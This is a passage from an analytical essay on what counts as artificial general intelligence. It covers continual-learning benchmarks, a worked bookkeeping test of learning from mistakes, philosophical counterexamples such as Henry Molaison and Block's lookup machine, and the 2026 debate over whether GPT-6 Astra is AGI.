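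In mid-2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also replied to Patel, arguing that reinforcement learning needn't be very different from how people learn at work, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI is worse at judging its own results and learns less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree. He also thought that something other than learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. For example, they couldn't match programmers who had three hours for a task, usually because the models got confused or were poor at acting on their own. METR's time horizons have lengthened a great deal since then, and the longer a model can work without getting confused, the more it matters whether it remembers its earlier work.

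### A model that writes its own lessons into its weights

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that updates its own weights. To learn the facts in a passage, it goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which the researchers call a "self-edit".
2. A program trains the model on this list and the passage, changing a small set of added weights.
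3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best answers.

The table shows how often a small model then answered correctly, depending on what it had trained on.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before step 4 | 39.7% |
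| The passage and statements by the much larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after step 4 | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so the model benefited from restating the facts in other ways. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where the model chose its own training settings, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it was trained to choose them. But there were only eight test puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

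As SEAL learned a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that tests each update before accepting it and rejects or weakens harmful ones. SEAL also needed questions with known answers to tell which self-edits worked, and testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. A deployed model would need another source for those questions and answers.

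### How much stored experience helps

A rising score over a series of tasks doesn't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once without. They calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

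A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering where things are helps.

The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, which gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it kept for itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its whole history, only 7.8% with a notepad, and 20.2% with Mem0, a program that extracts notes and retrieves them automatically. Keeping the whole history was hard to beat in these tests, but it had an advantage because each series contained only tens of problems. Asawa and colleagues didn't test systems that change their weights.

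Newer models gained less from experience than one might expect. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while the other started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the versions with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

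| Agent | Final score without experience | Change with experience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

Most of these comparisons come from a single pair of runs, so differences of less than a point mean little. The stronger agents could apparently work out again in half an hour what they could have remembered. Experience still saved them time, which would matter to users who pay by the hour.

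For one series, Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents notes from earlier problems in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. The relevant notes did not consistently lead to better final results than the irrelevant ones. An agent that improves after receiving notes may therefore not be improving because of their content.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 jobs, each made up of five connected assignments, and its agents keep their notes from one job to the next while their weights stay fixed. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each and 47.7% when it could get feedback on a failed submission and try once more. These scores mostly measure how much difficult work the agent can do, rather than how much it learns, because an assignment has about 27 requirements on average, the agent must meet all of them,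 and a failed assignment rules out the rest of that job. The paper acknowledges that measuring the benefit of retained knowledge would require a second run with the agent's notes wiped before each job.

### When a stored lesson does harm

A lesson learned from an error can become wrong when conditions change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the horizontal controls reverse between certain levels. In all three of its runs, Opus 5 learned the direction on the fourth level and applied it to the fifth, where it was wrong. In one run, the model corrected the direction and then applied the correction to the sixth level, where the controls had reversed again. In the other two, it did better on the sixth level because it tried both directions before settling on one.

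*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests whether memory can harm an agent's performance on programming tasks. It took 76 tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts, and examined how agents with five different memory systems failed on them. In 115 failed attempts, a stored memory had visibly influenced the wrong decision. The agents tended to reuse an old solution without checking whether it suited the new task. Some kept following it even after they had evidence against it.

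A system can also accumulate lessons and still repeat similar errors. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a run of 500 tasks in which an agent failed 142 times and added lessons as it went along. By an automatic measure of similarity, 115 of those failures were related to at least one later failure. This shows that the number of notes a system has written is a poor measure of what it has learned, though the lessons may have prevented other failures.

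The models of autumn 2026 have these problems too, because what they keep between sessions depends heavily on the harness. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls a robot in three different setups, and only one of them gives it a working memory and the results of its earlier attempts. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna with a harness that could pass notes to later sessions, but only if the agent asked for a note to be shared. Luna never asked in 600 sessions, so every session started with an empty notebook. Part of the harness had failed to load, including its tools for refining lessons, so the result isn't a fair measure of what Luna could retain. But a customer with the same faulty software would also have had an assistant that kept nothing from one session to the next.

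*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still argues that memory is the best place for agents to learn, because storing lessons there leaves the underlying model intact. It also distinguishes between testing whether an agent can retrieve a memory and testing whether its later work improves, and an employer needs the second test.

### A test with forty failures

Suppose the importer's system gets 40 invoices wrong in a month. After each error, the bookkeeper tells it which entry was wrong but doesn't explain the rule. A second copy of the system makes the same 40 errors and gets no feedback. A week later, both copies start new sessions and receive 40 new invoices, each a variant of one they got wrong. The copy that had feedback fails on 12, and the other fails on 36. The first copy also gets variants of 100 invoices that it used to handle correctly, and fails on 3.

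Without feedback, the system failed 36 of the 40 variants, so 4 would have come out right anyway, through luck or because they were easier. The feedback therefore prevented 24 failures, not 28. That is two-thirds of the 36 errors that would otherwise have happened again.

The 12 remaining failures show that the system did not apply every lesson. To help find out why, the bookkeeper can check the system's notes. If there is no note about the error, the system never recorded the lesson. If there is a note but the harness didn't load it, the problem is retrieval. If the note was in the context and the model made the same error anyway, better storage won't help.

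The 3 lost successes may be due to forgetting or misapplied lessons, but 3 failures in 100 give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The second copy should do the same 100 invoices, because it might get 2 wrong by chance, in which case the lessons would account for only about one of the 3 failures.

If all 3 are due to the lessons, whether the learning was worthwhile depends on how often the system failed to begin with. Let f be the share of its ordinary work that resembles the 40 failures. The lessons fix 24/40, or 60%, of that share and spoil 3% of the rest, so

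net gain = 0.6 × f − 0.03 × (1 − f)

If f is 10%, the system gets 3.3 more invoices right per hundred, and if f is 4%, it gets about 0.5 fewer right. The break-even point is just under 5%, so a system that is already right 97% of the time could learn from most of its mistakes and still get worse overall.

Some of the 100 invoices the system handled correctly before should closely resemble the failures but need a different answer, such as invoices from American suppliers who write the month first. Otherwise the test won't catch a system that now assumes every supplier writes the day first. A third copy of the system could receive notes from an unrelated business, to check whether the content of the notes matters. The bookkeeper should also repeat the test after a month and several hundred other jobs, and give it to a new clerk for comparison, since the clerk will have forgotten some things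 too.

### Learning from mistakes and recursive self-improvement

The term "self-improvement" can refer to a bookkeeping system learning to stop misreading dates or to an AI helping to build a better AI. Only the second is recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Continual Learning Exam* uses "RSI" in its subtitle, although it distinguishes gaining knowledge about tasks from improving the process of gaining it.

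Sonnet 4.6 showed ordinary lasting learning in *Continual Learning Bench*. Its sales forecasts had improved by the third problem in the series and stayed better than those it made without experience. The way it learned did not change, since it only had more history in its context.

The machine-learning research agents that Qin and colleagues study are the nearest current example of recursive self-improvement in their work. They trace this type of agent to *autoresearch*, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, in which an agent edits the code that trains a model, runs it, and keeps the change if the result is better. Such an agent improves the process that produces AI, but the process is recursive only if the improvements go into the agent that does the next round of research. SEAL is a borderline case. It learns to write better training material for itself, but its progress slowed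 after two rounds.

An agent can improve AI in this way without retaining what it learns. It usually starts each project with no memory of earlier ones, so it may find a better way to train a model and then, in its next project, repeat an experiment that has already failed.

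## Are adaptability and learning from mistakes enough?

General intelligence may require more than adapting to unfamiliar problems, correcting errors and remembering the lessons. The two-part definition might also exclude minds that are obviously intelligent. A simple way to check is to apply it to cases that people already have opinions about. In this table, the range S is the one that suits an employer, which is work an ordinary adult could learn to do acceptably within about three months.

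| Case | Acceptable across S? | Learns from its mistakes? | Would most people call it generally intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Molaison, a man with severe amnesia | At short tasks, but not at work that lasts for days | During a conversation, but he kept very little | Yes |
| A prehistoric hunter in a modern office | No | Yes | Yes |
| An imagined system that can do everything but never changes | Yes, until the work changes | No | Opinions differ |
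| A machine that looks up every reply in a list | Yes, for a limited time | It appears to | No |
| A rat | No | Yes, sometimes after one bad experience | No |
| A baby | No | Yes | Not yet |
| A program that learns any board game from its losses | No | Yes, at board games | No |
| An office system that needs a million examples per lesson | Yes, at the work it trained for | Yes, eventually | Opinions differ |

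### Intelligent people who fail the definition

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison could store almost no new facts or events. He could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. He could still reason well, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies (the average is 100). Few people would say that the operation ended his general intelligence, yet he fails the definition's requirement to learn from mistakes.

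He is an imperfect example, because the same paper argues that he also had trouble with language, and because he did learn some things. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could acquire motor skills and that he learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day. Other patients show the same combination more clearly. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with severe memory problems, an average IQ of 105 and no other difficulties in thinking.

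IQ tests slightly overstate the abilities of people with memory damage, because the questions are short and don't require remembering earlier events. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a man with a verbal IQ of 116 who had to give up his PhD after an illness damaged his memory. He could presumably still follow an argument as well as his fellow students, but research takes years and requires remembering earlier work.

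If the definition counts past learning, Molaison gets credit for the 27 years he spent learning from his mistakes before the operation. But a language model must then get credit too, because it learned a great deal before its developer fixed its weights.

The hunter in the table comes from *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025), which argues that prehistoric people certainly had general intelligence, so a definition shouldn't mention the tasks people do today. A hunter from 40,000 years ago would at first fail at everything in S, and might need years to learn to read an invoice. But if a modern family had raised her from birth, she would probably have become as good a bookkeeper as anyone.

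Molaison could do many things but learned very little, while the hunter can learn the work but can't yet do it. Both are generally intelligent, so neither half of the definition is necessary for intelligence in the everyday sense. But an employer who wants to hand over a job without knowing what it will involve needs both. A system that fails the definition may still be intelligent, as Molaison was.

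### A machine that looks everything up

It's hard to see how a system that never changes could stay acceptable at everything. It would already have to be ready for next year's tax rules and suppliers that don't exist yet. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stays acceptable in conversation without changing.

Block's programmers write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and people can only type so fast. The machine then works like this:

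1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

If a machine's programmers choose the replies that somebody's Aunt Bertha might give, a judge will think he is talking to Aunt Bertha. Yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

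The list never changes, but the machine would still appear to learn. Suppose it misreads a date and the judge explains that this supplier writes the day first. Every conversation on the list that includes this correction continues sensibly, so the machine gets the next date right. Block also extends the idea to a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, arguing that its senses need only deliver a finite number of different signals. Until the list runs out, such a robot would pass any test of either half of the definition.

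Nobody could build it. Block himself mentions an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Just six sentences allow 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) considers the physical limits on storing and moving information. According to its author's summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorizing machine could pass a test lasting at most a few seconds.

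Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If an unintelligent machine could meet a definition of intelligence, the definition is wrong even if nobody can build the machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes this further in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to help decide.

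McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that a table-lookup program is as unintelligent as it seems. If scientists had a program that accurately modelled a human mind, and automatically converted it into a table of its replies to every possible conversation, the table would be a faster version of the original program. McDermott thinks we should credit it with whatever intelligence the original had. I find this hard to judge, because a complete record of what a mind would have said might be a kind of mind or just a recording.

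Someone judging a real system can leave that question open. A system that copes with long, unfamiliar jobs can't have stored all its answers, so it must be working many of them out. The practical danger is that it has stored *some* of them. Another of Block's examples suggests a way to check. A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Anyone could expose him by making him play one grandmaster alone.

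Behaviour is therefore good evidence of intelligence when the tester can vary the situation and knows what the system's makers prepared it for. She can't learn what they prepared it for just by watching the system work.

### Learners that nobody would call AGI

If general intelligence required only adaptability and learning from mistakes, rats and babies would have it. Rats move into new buildings, find the food and learn their way around. A rat that gets sick after eating something unfamiliar will often avoid it from then on, which is faster learning than most AI systems are capable of.

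Some game programs would meet a definition based only on adaptability and learning from mistakes. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing millions of games against itself. A successor that could do the same for any board game, including a newly invented one, would adapt to new games and learn from every loss, but it couldn't do tasks outside board games, such as answering a letter from a tenant.

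The okay-everywhere bar excludes all three because none of them can do the work in S. This result depends on which tasks the judge includes in S. If S contained only board games, the game program would pass and the rat would still fail.

The baby is different because it will be able to do the work one day. It would already count under Wang and Goertzel's idea of potential, given the right experience. It doesn't count under the two-part definition, which seems right for an employer, who can't wait twenty years. But she might well buy a "baby" system that could learn the work in a week, so she mainly cares how long the learning takes.

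The system that needs a million examples does all its usual work acceptably and eventually learns from its mistakes. But if a supplier sends the importer 40 invoices a month, the system will need more than 2,000 years to learn that supplier's date format. The wording of the two-part definition doesn't exclude this system, because "gets better by learning from its own mistakes" doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

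The definition therefore needs to limit the time, money and mistakes a system takes to learn. A simple limit is that it should need no more corrections than an ordinary new employee would. This is a rough version of Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, which is more exact but which nobody can calculate. The mistakes that count should be those that affect someone. The importer has good reason to object to a million wrong payments, but not to a system practising on a million invented invoices overnight for a few dollars.

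### Autonomy and robustness

Even with that limit, some critics think the definition leaves out something essential, such as autonomy. Autonomy can mean either completing a long task without help or choosing one's own goals.

The okay-everywhere bar already covers long jobs if S includes them, and a tester can measure performance on them by counting how often a person has to step in. Whether general intelligence requires choosing goals is more controversial. In another comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in response to new situations. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it needn't. They accept that current models don't start anything unprompted, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner complains that they give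 very little argument for this and don't address the actual concern.

A better counterexample than an oracle is a clerk who never proposes a project of her own but does whatever her employer asks and works out how to do it. She is clearly generally intelligent. She does set smaller goals, such as finding a missing receipt, and drops them if they prove hopeless. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* similarly points out that people can identify key problems, set priorities and know when to give up. A tester can check whether a system knows when to give up by including a part of the job that nobody could complete and seeing whether the system reports that it can't be done.

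Robustness means that a system's performance doesn't collapse when something changes slightly. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus consider it essential to AGI. They cite a study of medical models that became unstable after minor changes to the questions. The same models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't really using it.

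Perfect robustness can't be a requirement, because people have false memories and fall for optical illusions. A reader of Daily Nous argues that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her answers might be weak, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. That may no longer be true, but it is easy to test by asking the system how confident it is in each answer and comparing this with how often it is right. A tester can also change a name or the order of the paragraphs and see whether the answer changes. An employer who sets a sensible pass mark already requires this kind of robustness, so it isn't an extra requirement.

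### Inventing new ideas

Hassabis has suggested a much harder requirement, sometimes called the Einstein test. A developer would train a system only on what people knew before Einstein's work on relativity, then see whether it came up with the theory. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) asks a similar question about quantum mechanics, and whether a special ingredient in human minds allowed us to invent it. It argues that the question matters beyond human vanity because quantum mechanics gave us semiconductors and therefore modern computers.

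Millions of intelligent people had access to the physics of 1905 and didn't discover relativity, so a test that requires this discovery would exclude almost everyone who has ever lived. Such a test makes sense only if the standard for general intelligence is humanity as a whole.

Testing whether an AI system trained only on text from before 1905 could discover relativity would be difficult. Far less text survives from that period than modern models train on, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from. A single modern sentence in the training data could reveal the answer, and so could the wording of the testers' question. Even a success would be hard to interpret. If a thousand copies produced a thousand theories, the testers would recognize relativity because they already know it is right, whereas physicists at the time had to find that out.

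Ordinary people invent things on a smaller scale. A clerk might think of a way to match payments to invoices after a supplier changes its numbering. A judge can put problems like that in S, and the planned ARC-AGI-4 is also meant to test for new ideas in small tasks. Invention at this scale is part of adaptation, so the two-part definition already requires it.

### Having a body

Whether S should include physical tasks depends on the system's equipment, but some people make the stronger claim that intelligence itself needs a body. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that babies learn through touch, movement and imitation, and that these experiences ground their later abstract reasoning. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), a post by researchers at Brown University, also says that fluent language leaves out something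 profound.

Chen and colleagues reply that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects on Daily Nous that the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. He adds that Hawking did have a body, and that the point of having a body is to get feedback from the world and respond to it.

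Hawking's case shows that someone can keep his intelligence after losing nearly all movement. But he had learned to walk and handle things as a child, so his case doesn't show that intelligence could develop without a body. Conner's argument from feedback doesn't settle this either, because a system can also get feedback from software, such as when a program it wrote crashes.

The claim that intelligence can't develop without a body is testable. If it is right, a system that has never had a body should fail at some of the work in S, even though the work isn't physical. If the system passes, bodily experience wasn't necessary for that work.

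### Understanding and consciousness

Other critics say a language model doesn't understand anything, however good its answers are. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that we can justifiably infer understanding from people's behaviour but not from a language model's. Nobody fully knows how human minds work, so we have no explanation for what people do other than understanding. But we know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any understanding. To establish that a system is AGI, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

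No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does has a physical explanation. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. An account of how a model produces text doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, just as a complete account of a calculator's circuits doesn't show that it isn't adding. We also know less about the mechanism than Vannacci suggests. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article for the University of California that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

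Maudlin's version of the argument is more careful. A quick look at an apple in a shop is enough for him to conclude that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if he knew that people had spent years making convincing fake fruit. His argument is a good reason to test a language model much harder than a person, but not to ignore the results.

Some kinds of understanding can be tested. Chen and colleagues say a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. The importer could test his system by asking what would happen to Friday's deliveries if the port closed on Wednesday. If understanding never affects a system's answers or actions, no test of its work will detect it.

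Consciousness is harder to test for, because there is no agreed way to detect it from outside. It is also hard to find a counterexample that everyone accepts. Block describes people who say they would still consider their most valuable colleague intelligent if he turned out to be run by a network of tiny people inside his head. Block disagrees, because he thinks what happens inside matters. An employer who only wants the accounts done can use the two-part definition without taking a side.

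### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 Nature published the article by Chen and colleagues, four researchers in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from an informal definition of artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and conclude that current language models meet it.

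They think that people recognise general intelligence from clear examples and don't need an exact boundary. Humans have it and pocket calculators don't. They look for breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. Johnson explains that they also list four things general intelligence does not require:

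- perfection, since even experts have gaps in their knowledge;
- mastery of everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task;
- a human way of thinking, since the brain is only one possible design;
- superintelligence, since people don't have that either.

They describe three levels of evidence rather than relying on one test. The lowest is ordinary conversation. Researchers at the same university found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

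In a short reply in Nature and a longer one in Marcus's newsletter, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores on benchmarks with flexibility in the real world, which is what AGI originally meant. They say that developers train models for the tests and that the models then do worse in slightly different situations. They also say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up their work and correct it.

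The two sides agree about more than the tone of the exchange suggests.

| Question | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do high scores carry over to unfamiliar work? | Well enough | Often not | A fact |
| Do models choose their own goals? | No, but they needn't | No, and they should | The word |
| Do errors disqualify a model? | No, people make them too | Yes, if they are systematic | Partly a fact (how many errors, and of what kind), partly the word |
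| Does it matter how a system reaches its answers? | Behaviour is the evidence we use for people | Yes, different processes can give the same answer | A fact if the difference ever affects behaviour, otherwise the word |

Whether models can handle unfamiliar work matters most, and the answer changed during the year. In March, models failed almost completely at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score when its harness preserved its memory. The complaint about long tasks is also weaker now, as METR's time horizons show. But models still depend heavily on people and harnesses to keep what they learn from one week to the next.

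They also offer economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because factors such as cost, regulation and habit also slow firms' adoption of technology. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that companies had given AI systems whole jobs and then taken those jobs back.

They use two examples to argue that similar behaviour can hide different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When there was little evidence, though, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

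In both examples, the difference shows up in behaviour. The pigeon can't do much else with its idea of a person, and the models were too confident. A broader test would have revealed both problems, so the examples are good arguments against narrow tests, but they don't show that good behaviour across a wide range of tests would be misleading.

The dispute about learning speed is almost entirely about what "intelligence" means. Both sides agree that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner would be a much better choice for a game neither had seen. An employer whose work keeps changing should care about the difference, even if it doesn't affect whether the slower player is intelligent.

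The history of the term doesn't settle the argument either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that definitions based on economically useful work weaken the original meaning. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about machines that could replace people at work. The researchers who later popularized the term did care about learning and flexibility, so both sides can cite precedents.

*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) helps explain why the slip matters. It argues that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many goals in many environments rather than one unified capacity, and that AI may combine superhuman insight with errors few humans would make. If so, two people could agree about everything a model can and can't do and still disagree about whether it has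 reached "human level".

David Duffy, another reader of Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions, such as patients who can't recall their previous conversations. He doesn't think such people lack general intelligence, and he is surely right about Molaison. If the models are like Molaison in this respect, Chen and colleagues may be right to call them intelligent, even if the letting agent would still be right not to leave one in charge for a week.

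## A worked judgement: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

Chen and colleagues judged the models of early 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and prominent people have described each as AGI or close to it. Some of these people didn't define the term, so anyone checking their claims has to choose the definition, the range of situations and the pass mark.

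### What people said in September 2026

At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his guess that people will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a less cautious statement from an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." In spring he had said he was only 70 to 80% there.

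He was giving his own opinion. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that the launch materials make no formal claim. When a reporter asked whether his statement was an official announcement, he replied that the term AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). His statement is hard to check because a spiritual concept can't be tested.

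Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". TechSpot notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that the first time, he did define AGI, as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. An agent could meet that definition with one lucky app and be useless at everything else. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

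In September he gave no definition. Gary Marcus complained about this within hours, and Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that declaring AGI without first saying what it is confuses the debate. Marcus also thought Astra fell short of the usual definitions. But on launch day, his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had called the model impressive, and he was delighted that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

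Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If even one of these belongs in S, it would refute the claim that Astra is okay at everything, but not the claim that it is okay at most tasks. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

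Others looked for indirect signs. Huxiu argues that the dispute shows AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if a system had reached it. Irving's point about vague destinations suggests otherwise, since people who mean different things by AGI disagree most when a system gets close. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect explosive growth from AI to affect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Rates should rise because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms have more reason to borrow. But this tests whether investors expect a boom, and a system could meet the two-part definition without causing one.

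### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is linked to the main academic conference and journal on AGI, took a more direct approach by comparing the evidence for Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. These include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the Robot Student Test requires it to earn a degree, and the Employment Test requires a system to do the jobs people are paid to do. The Society also lists psychometric tests, METR's time horizons, *Levels of AGI*, Atari games, and research on robots, self-driving cars and automated science.

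Astra had direct results on several newer benchmarks. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 itself, while most of the other figures come from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration by typed commands | 57.9% |
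| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult expert questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes with several steps | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. It says nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities researchers have proposed. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the review separates four kinds of evidence: results for Astra, results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities with no comparable test. The Society concluded that the published evidence didn't yet justify calling Astra AGI.

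It was right to keep the earlier models' results separate, because a new model usually, but not always, keeps the abilities of the old one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Artificial Analysis's tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

The Society also warns against giving Astra credit for another model's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof that would settle a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that software can check. If the proof is right, the internal model is remarkably good at mathematics, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

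### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out the bet's ten tasks in December 2024, and the two men agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They described four as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people in the world.

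"Untested" in this table means that there is no published result for Astra or Fable 5.2 that clearly fits the task.

| Task | Standard | Nearest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Untested |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including things it only implies | Ordinary adult | Untested |
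| Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Untested |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, on small games only |
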